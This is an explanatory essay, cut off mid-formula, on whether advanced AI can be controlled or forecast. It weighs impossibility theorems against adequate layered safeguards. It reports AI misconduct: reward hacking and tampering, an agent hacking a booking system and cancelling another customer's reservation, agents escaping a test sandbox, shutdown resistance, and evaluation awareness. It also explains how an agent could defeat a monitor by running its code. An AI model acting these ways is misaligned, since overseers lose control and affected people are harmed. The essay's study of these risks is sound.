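# Limits of controlling and forecasting advanced AI systems, and the role of international bodies

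## What does it mean to control an AI system, or to forecast what it will do?

Controlling an AI system means being able to direct, constrain and stop it reliably. Forecasting it means knowing in advance how it will behave, what its successors will be able to do, or how soon they will arrive. Both have become practical problems because companies now build AI systems that act on their own for long stretches and whose behaviour no engineer writes by hand. Some researchers hold that full control of the most advanced systems is impossible in principle. Others think the limits are narrower, or that good safety engineering can cope with them. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

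Many of the definitions in use come from a few official bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to write yearly assessments of the evidence, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The resolution that created the Panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of states and other parties that first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and receives the Panel's reports. A separate group of over 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. National AI safety and security institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and study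 their risks. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups did not overlap.

### How a frontier model gets its behaviour

A programmer who wants a thermostat to switch the heating on below 19 degrees writes that rule into its code. Anyone who can read the code then knows what the thermostat will do at 18.

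Developers make a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, by training a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, images and code. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the same error slightly less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, because the model learns from data instead of hand-written instructions and comes to rely on patterns that the training process found and nobody coded.

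Pre-training produces a model that continues text fluently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that fluency is easier to produce than accuracy. Even a fluent and accurate model may not do what a user wants, so developers train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated behaviour more frequent. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests.

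Training can produce behaviour that the developers did not intend. Suppose they want working software and reward a system for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The system can raise its score by writing good software, or by writing programs that merely recognise the tests and return the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The training algorithm responds only to the score, so it will strengthen either habit. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists reward hacking among the ways in which training can give rise to goals that nobody chose, along with reward tampering, where a system interferes with the scoring itself.

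Developers have the complete model and can print out every weight, but they have no way to get from those billions of numbers to a statement like "this model will never delete a customer's records". Interpretability research is working on this problem, and some of it looks promising. One technique trains a small detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. Still, Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of models as poorly understood. The main way to find out how a model behaves is to run it and watch. An evaluation is a structured way of doing this, which tests what a model can do or tends to do.

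### From model to agent

A model by itself turns an input into an output and then stops. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop inside a program. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model outputs a next step, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the output marks the task as finished or a limit ends the loop. The UN Scientific Panel therefore defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal.

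A person using a chatbot reads each answer and decides what to do about it, while a person using an agent sets a goal and perhaps a few limits, then leaves the means to the system. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that an agent keeps working after the human has walked away, and the human can go to sleep. This makes agents useful, but it also means that a mistake can be a wrong payment or a deleted file rather than a bad paragraph, and that people have less chance to step in first.

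### Direct, constrain, stop

The same Anadolu article describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. The agent pursued the right goal, but constraint, a separate part of control, failed.

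In a slightly different version of the story, direction fails instead. The man asks for a beginners' class on a weekday evening, and the agent, whose training rewarded completed bookings, puts him in the advanced class at six in the morning because that one has space. The agent has broken no rule and would cancel the booking if he told it to, but he could not get it to aim for what he wanted.

Or the agent finds the right class by fair means, but then he hurts his back and cancels. The app shows "cancelled", but the agent had handed the job to a second process, which keeps running and charges his card at midnight, so the attempt to stop it has failed. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence systems in Eurasia Review, describes a military version in which the main interface acknowledges an operator's order while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments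 through another service. It also argues that people must be able to intervene within the time the task allows, which seems right, since a stop button is of little use if it takes effect after the money has gone.

Sources define loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. The wording leaves open whether one of these failures is enough or all three must occur together. Bengio and colleagues use the term much more narrowly, for cases where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this.

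The difference between the two definitions explains some apparent contradictions. In November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that such events were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He was referring to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet the stricter definition. Whether it meets the looser one depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which is probably the most useful approach because it distinguishes an unauthorised action that someone notices and reverses from a system that nobody can bring back under control.

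Misalignment is a separate idea, though the two often occur together. It means that a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. The Panel's September brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes it from ordinary error. Making a system more competent usually reduces errors caused by missing knowledge, misread requests or random slips. But it can make the effects of misalignment worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

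Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this vocabulary in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the July agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts follow when a developer gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces few norms. In their view, talking about what the agents wanted shifts the blame from the company to the machine. The brief includes a caveat that words such as "goal" and "seek" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply no humanlike mind, but Tucker and colleagues point to passages that are inconsistent with it, such as the description of agents that "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group.

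They have a strong case on responsibility, but the control problem remains. A system's makers have still failed to direct it if it does exactly what its training shaped it to do but not what they meant. None of the three parts of control requires a view about machine minds.

Researchers approach the problem in two ways, a division that The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes as an old one in the field. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the objectives its developers intended, which mainly helps to direct it. Researchers in external control and security try to limit what a system can do, whatever its objectives, which helps to constrain and stop it. Success in one approach can partly make up for failure in the other.

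### Full control and adequate control

The word "reliably" can refer to two different standards of control. Full control means the system is guaranteed to follow direction, stay within its limits and stop on command in every case it could meet. Adequate control means its failure rate is low enough given the stakes.

Similar statements about controlling AI often concern different standards. The UN Scientific Panel is denying full control when it writes that there are no scientific guarantees against agents violating their instructions. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, did the same when she told reporters that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues make a claim about adequate control when they write that current techniques reduce failure rates,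 but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Their claim is more worrying, because people accept some technologies without guarantees, such as aircraft engines, when failures are rare enough.

Whether control of an AI system is adequate depends on how often the system fails, how many tasks it performs, and how much damage a failure could do. If the chance of a serious failure on one task is *p*, and the system performs *n* independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure over a million tasks is 63%. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, so at one task per person that rate would mean about a thousand failures a week. That is adequate if the failures are booking errors, but not if a single failure could do irreversible damage. As the worst outcome gets worse,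 the tolerable failure rate shrinks towards zero, and adequate control comes very close to meaning full control. Much of the argument over whether AI is "controllable" is therefore about how bad the worst failure could be.

The two standards also require different evidence, a proof for full control and measurement for adequate control. Measuring low failure rates takes many trials. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, *n* independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Copies of one model also share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Failures can therefore cluster, which the formula does not account for because it assumes independent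 trials.

Engineers in other fields get low failure rates by stacking safeguards, each of which catches some of what the others miss. Three layers that each fail one time in a hundred would together fail one time in a million, provided that they fail independently. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Scientific Panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned to manage high-risk systems with layered safeguards, incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but she doubts that those practices will be enough for more capable agents. In the press release that carries her remarks, the panel treats it as an open question whether today's safeguards will hold up against agents that can understand them and plan a way around them. Unlike an engine, such an agent might search for gaps between safeguards and choose its way past one layer with the next in mind. The layers' failures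 would then not be independent, and multiplying their failure rates would give an estimate that is far too low.

### What people try to forecast

Claims that AI is unpredictable run together at least three questions, and a good answer to one may be no help with the others.

One kind of forecast concerns what a given system will do. Because the system already exists, people can test it and may be able to estimate how often it will misbehave without knowing when, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, widens this gap because a model that behaves differently under test does not show testers how it will behave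 after release.

Forecasting also includes predicting what the next system will be able to do. Forecasters cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they extrapolate from the test results of earlier ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN Scientific Panel. But a correct forecast that scores will keep rising can still miss the ability that matters, because new capabilities sometimes appear without warning and progress is uneven. The leading systems of early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture.

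Forecasting also involves the speed of the field as a whole, which depends on money, chips, energy, data and ideas, and on how far AI comes to speed up AI research. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Panel cites a finding that this length has been doubling every four to seven months for certain software tasks. If the trend holds, a model that can complete one-hour tasks today would be followed in two years by models that can complete tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate, or 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work, at the faster rate. For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a continuation and a dramatic acceleration all plausible.

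Uncertainty about speed contributes to what both assessments call the evidence dilemma. Governments may get firm evidence of a risk too late to act on it, but acting early can commit them to measures that don't work. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Safety Report relied on research published before December 2025 when it judged that the systems of the time could not pose loss-of-control risks, in its strict sense of the term, and by the following summer OpenAI was testing different systems.

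## Do mathematical results show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Full control means a guarantee that covers every case, so mathematics could in principle prove it possible or impossible. Several researchers think mathematics has already proved it impossible. They rely on impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can meet a stated requirement in every case. The most important is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever finish running.

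The core proofs are short and sound. People disagree about whether controlling an AI system requires the thing that the proofs rule out.

### From the halting problem to a harm checker

It is easy to see that a program that counts down from ten will stop and that one that keeps adding one to a number will not. It is much harder to tell whether a program will stop if it checks the even numbers from four upwards until it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture since 1742.

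No program can act as a perfect halting checker, which would take any program and any input, always finish, and correctly report whether that program finishes or runs forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "finishes", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

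Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a program, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. This program, too, always finishes and is never wrong. With such a checker, operators could easily contain a dangerous AI by checking it first and starting it only if the result was FALSE.

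Now take any program T and any input I, and wrap them in a new program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm first runs T on I in isolation, so that T cannot hurt anyone. Once T finishes, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches that instruction. It follows that

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with the harm checker could therefore find out whether any given program halts by wrapping it in HaltHarm and running the checker on the result. Turing proved this is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist. If the wrapped program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, the checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

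This theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available to it. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

### Rice's theorem

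The same argument works for properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns which outputs a program produces from which inputs. The length of a program's code, which anyone can find by counting, is not a semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for an AI agent, "Never takes an action outside the permitted set".

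Alignment, in the sense of a system doing what its developers intend, is a non-trivial semantic property if someone can define it precisely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore applies Rice's theorem to it directly. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a teaching proposal, extends the point to commercial claims. Vendors of automated content moderation, code review and AI verification tend to treat reliability as a matter of effort, and the proposal would have students ask which of the vendors' claims would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs. The exercise is useful because no vendor can deliver a tool that catches every unsafe program.

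People can sometimes recognize a non-trivial property in a particular program, even though the theorem shows that no program can decide that property for all programs. For example, "plays chess better than any human" is a non-trivial property, and people still noticed when a chess program beat the world champion. The theorem is therefore not enough to support the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property.

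A more serious over-reading is to treat "undecidable" as meaning "false". Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, present undecidability as a reason why misalignment is inevitable. Undecidability alone does not establish this. Even if no general method can establish that systems are aligned, some may still be aligned, with or without a proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* concludes, among other things, that a system can be safe even if a given formal framework cannot prove it.

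Based on their result, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. They ran ten debates on ethical topics between language models, with some participants assigned to provoke the others, and analysed 1,029 comments. Open models changed their positions more often than proprietary ones, which the researchers take as a sign of useful diversity. A debate differs greatly from a contest over money or computing power, so the experiment is weak evidence that a group of misaligned agents would restrain a dangerous one.

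### What the theorem rules out

The proof rules out only a checker that accepts every program, always returns a verdict and is never wrong. An engineer can give up any one of these requirements.

An engineer could let the checker return "unknown" when it cannot decide. Turing's theorem does not rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program, since a checker that rejects every program meets that standard. Approving the safe programs is harder. A perfect simulation would eventually reveal any harm a program is going to do, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never do harm. That takes a proof, and any sound set of proof rules will miss some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping for AI agents, contains a theorem about this limit. A safety inspector can tolerate the limit, because a program that nobody can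 prove safe stays switched off and the developer loses only a product.

Another way around the theorem is to accept some errors, as Alfonseca and colleagues do. They write that in the best case "we have to deal with an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". By the standards of the previous section, an arbitrarily small error rate is adequate control for nearly any purpose. The theorem also doesn't establish any particular error rate, because a checker's mistakes might all involve programs that nobody would ever write.

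This passage was a late addition. In an early draft, also titled *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) described containment as impossible in principle. By 2021 they had changed "containment" to "total containment" and added the remark about error rates. The Max Planck Society, one of the institutions behind the study, titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond what the paper proves.

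The third option is to restrict which programs the checker has to deal with, as programmers routinely do. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), a physics paper that borrows from computer science, gives the example of type systems, which are rules in a programming language that limit how programmers can combine pieces of code. The rules exclude some programs that would have worked, but they let a computer check certain properties of every remaining program before it runs.

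The theorem is also about prediction, since the harm checker has to classify a program before it starts. An operator who can switch HaltHarm off after an hour, or who has disconnected it from anything it could use to hurt people, doesn't need to know whether T halts. Stopping and constraining a system depend much less on prediction than the other parts of control do. They do depend on people noticing trouble in time, which a theorem about programs can neither guarantee nor rule out.

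### Does the argument reach real AI systems?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for narrow classes of programs, and that engineers have used it in train scheduling. But they think a superintelligence couldn't be this narrow, because to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change it would need an all-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

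The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) a month after the original paper came out. Its researchers point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, developers need to know about the particular program they have written, not about every possible program. The original paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER notes that a person with pencil and paper can do that too, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code.

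CSER is right about the mathematics, and the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues includes an example, the busy beaver. A busy beaver is a program that, among all programs of its size, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability means the methods must get more complex without limit as the programs grow, but any given size may still be solvable.

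Companies, however, have moved toward the kind of AI that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, one that can run arbitrary code. An agent with a command line can write a new program and run it, and an AI that never ran arbitrary code would lack much of what makes the agents now on sale useful.

Some guarantees could hold even then. A sandbox is a sealed computing environment, and if it has no network connection, no program inside it can send an email, whatever that program computes. Engineers need to verify only the sandbox, which is one piece of software of manageable size, and not the programs that might run in it. CSER mentions that researchers have verified an operating system. Real sandboxes have security holes, as the July incident at OpenAI showed, but these are faults in particular software, and Turing's theorem doesn't make them unavoidable.

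Today's models also differ from the idealised computers in the theorem, which have unlimited memory. As Melo and colleagues explain, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input, so it always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and check every output. The halting problem returns only when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to produce long texts and to build agents, and a hard limit on the number of steps removes it again.

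This makes the check decidable but not feasible. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^301 possible values, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. For existing systems, the number of possible inputs is therefore a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Mathematical techniques may reduce this obstacle, for example by analyzing large groups of inputs together, and the theorem does not rule that out.

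### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument, first in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and then in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The journal version defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

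He distinguishes kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, the car's model of the passenger indicates that he probably wants a toilet, so it pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car drives him to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would be good for him.

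Yampolskiy claims that none of these can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. His case against explicit control is a paradox in which a system is given the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order demanded. He argues that the system is not under control in either case. He models the paradox on the liar sentence ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

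The paradox does show that no system can carry out every order anyone could phrase, but a passenger seems to lose nothing by this. "Disobey!" doesn't describe anything the passenger wants the car to do, and a human employee couldn't carry it out either. A developer could have the car reject the order as meaningless, or accept only a fixed list of commands, including "stop", in which the paradox cannot arise.

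Delegated control fails by definition, because people are not in control if the system decides everything. Yampolskiy adds that it might also be unsafe, even if the system aims at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Those wishes may be unacceptable to people as they are now, whom the system could then overrule or alter to fit.

Yampolskiy's argument is weakest on implicit and aligned control, the kinds that developers are actually trying to achieve, because he has no separate proof against them. He treats them as compromises between the extremes, which trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He also accepts that a system at a suitable point between the extremes could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk", which amounts to adequate control. He differs from more optimistic researchers here because he thinks partial safety isn't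 good enough where human extinction is possible, which is a judgement about stakes that no theorem can establish.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy also, in effect, places the burden of proof on those who think AI is controllable. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. By his argument, those who think it is would have to answer his proof, the impossibility results from other fields, the record of AI failures, and the possibility that someone deliberately builds a malicious system.

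He quotes people who see it differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is himself very pessimistic, pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

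Anyone who claims that control is mathematically impossible has to prove it, and Yampolskiy's arguments don't do so for the kinds of control that matter most. A company that wants to release a system that could do irreversible damage also has a burden of proof, and it can't meet that burden by pointing out that nobody has proved the system uncontrollable. Similarly, regulators require trials of new drugs without first having to show that safe drugs are impossible.

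Yampolskiy's evidence from other fields has a similar gap. He reasons that if solving the control problem requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem, the control problem is unsolvable too. The inference is valid, so his conclusion depends on whether control requires the sub-problem. A 2023 survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy collects many more impossibility results, and the same question applies to each.

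One of his own examples, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, shows that an impossibility can matter little in practice. A regulator that acts only on errors can never be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero, it would lose the information it needs to work. The thermostat in the previous section is such a regulator, since it turns on the heating only after the room gets slightly too cold. This design cannot control the temperature perfectly, but it still keeps the room comfortable.

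### Haider's five constraints

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives a wider set of reasons to think that complete control over a superintelligence is unattainable. She defines complete control as being able to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Her five constraints, which differ a good deal in strength, are incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability.

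The argument from incomputability is the one Alfonseca and colleagues make, and the argument from incompleteness is Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" paradox, with its link to Gödel. Both therefore have the problems described above.

Unverifiability concerns systems that design their own successors. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Before building a more powerful Deep Thought 2.0 that works in the same way, it would need to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in advance that everything it proves is true, let alone everything a stronger system proves.

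This limits one style of self-improvement, in which each generation gives blanket approval to the reasoning of the next. But Deep Thought 1.0 could still prove narrower claims about its successor, such as that its code contains no way to alter the off switch. People could also check the successor with other tools, or decline to build it.

Haider's evidence for incorrigibility, meaning resistance to correction or shutdown, consists of models and simulations. In one simulation by Ryan Carey, an AI that was supposed to follow shutdown commands could ignore them when its reward function didn't give shutdown enough weight. Haider also describes work by Nate Soares and colleagues on making an AI indifferent to whether people shut it down. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep its off switch working. If maintaining the switch takes any effort or resources, the system will let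 it decay or build helper programs that lack one. These results show that particular designs fail, which is weaker evidence than a proof that control is impossible.

Indeterminacy may be the most important of the five constraints, although it's the least mathematical. Haider argues that nobody can reduce human moral judgement to a complete set of rules. Her example is a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and injure its passengers. Moral theories differ on the right choice, and real situations keep producing cases that the people writing the rules didn't foresee. If she is right, the difficulty begins before any checker runs, because nobody can specify exactly what it should look for.

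Haider thinks complete control is impossible and wants researchers to work on adequate control instead. She recommends monitoring AI systems while they run, keeping humans involved in decisions, and using formal verification for the partial assurance it can give.

### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability proof and conclude that, since nobody can check an arbitrary AI after training, developers should build AI that people can check from the start. Developers would begin with a small set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They present this approach as in line with a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable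 general AI.

One version works with any model that always finishes running. A judge function checks each input and output, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If the judge returns 0, the system replaces the output with a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. The combined system can therefore never release an output that the judge would reject, whatever the model produces.

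The model has to finish, or the judge will never receive anything to look at. This is why Melo and colleagues want a guarantee that AI systems halt. The crudest method is a counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest rewarding the system according to

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching a state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a cost that keeps rising with running time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. Past that point, carrying on is always a losing choice.

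The counter looks much more dependable than the formula. The formula works only if the system maximises *U*, and trained systems can end up with goals that differ from their reward, a danger Melo and colleagues discuss. A counter outside the model works whatever the model's goals are, as long as the model can't interfere with it. Neither would have been enough in the Pilates example, where a second process kept running.

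Melo and colleagues write that once a system always halts, its alignment becomes decidable. This holds only if input length is limited. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program T for *n* steps, and do harm only if T has finished by then. This program halts for every *n*, but knowing whether it is safe for every *n* requires knowing whether T ever halts. Engineers can avoid the problem by limiting both input length and running time.

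All of this relies on the judge, and nobody knows how to write one for harm in general. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter. A judge is easy to write for some properties. For example, if a model's output is supposed to be a probability, a line of code can force it to lie between 0 and 1. "Does not harm anyone" is harder to define, for the reasons Haider gives under indeterminacy. Melo and colleagues regard the filters that developers already use to detect and block harmful outputs from language models as the closest existing equivalent to their judge. But these filters learn from examples, so they come without a guarantee and can fail on cases unlike their training data.

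Even with a perfect definition of harm, judging whether an AI's output is harmless requires a model of how the world will respond to it. Whether a command to open a valve is harmless, for example, depends on what is in the pipe and who is standing at the other end. A proof of safety is therefore only as good as the model, which usually falls short because the modellers left something out. Engineers might prove that a sealed computer cannot send data over a network, but the AI inside might persuade a member of staff to carry the data out. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this kind of manipulation as a weakness of AI systems that only answer questions.

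These objections apply most strongly to the broadest promises of provable safety. Provable safety is a realistic aim for a sandbox, a payment limit or an off switch, which have short specifications and few components. It isn't yet realistic for a general assistant that is supposed to avoid every kind of harm in an open-ended environment.

### What remains possible

Undecidable programs like HaltHarm hardly ever turn up by accident, and CSER observes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A capable agent, however, could make that effort. The proof by Melo and colleagues uses an adversary that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. An agent that could read and run its monitor's code would be in much the same position. It would get past a monitor that allows everything it cannot show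 to be dangerous. A monitor that blocks everything it cannot show to be safe would stop the agent, but it would also block a lot of useful work, which gives a company in a hurry an obvious reason to prefer the more permissive kind.

The theorems therefore rule out full control in one strong sense, because no general method can correctly certify every AI system as safe or unsafe. Full control of a particular system, against a precise specification and within fixed limits, remains mathematically possible. For today's agents, researchers still lack a specification, a model of the world and a feasible way to check a very large network.

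The theorems establish almost nothing about whether advanced AI can be controlled adequately. None of them sets a minimum failure rate for a real system doing real tasks, or shows that the achievable rate is low enough given the damage a failure could do. Yampolskiy argues separately that people cannot predict what a more intelligent system will do. If that holds, developers would be designing safeguards against actions they cannot foresee.

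## Can people predict the actions of a system more capable than they are?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions by doing whatever they predicted the machine would do, and would therefore be as smart as the machine. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

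He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if its final goals are known. He acknowledges that this leaves room for forecasts that are better than chance. The proof shows that people will sometimes be wrong about a smarter system, but not how often or about what. Only a person who could predict every decision would contradict the definition of superintelligence. Someone could predict that the machine will answer "four" when asked for two plus two, or get 99 out of 100 decisions right, without contradicting it.

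### Less sure of the moves, more sure of the result

This problem first arose for novelists, because an author can't supply the thoughts of a character who is much cleverer than the author. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the editor's rejection letter, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem to the future as a whole. He wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology had come up against "an opaque wall", and that creating greater-than-human intelligence would force everyone to discard their old models.

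Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes the less absolute claim that when a program is better than its observers at something, they become less sure of its next action and more sure of the final outcome. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, knew that it would try to win, but they couldn't predict its exact moves, or they could have played as well as it did.

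Arbital uses an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue to show how someone can predict who will win without being able to predict the winner's moves. On every turn, an amateur estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, yet the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength that the amateur missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

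Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player with a rating advantage of *d* points has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

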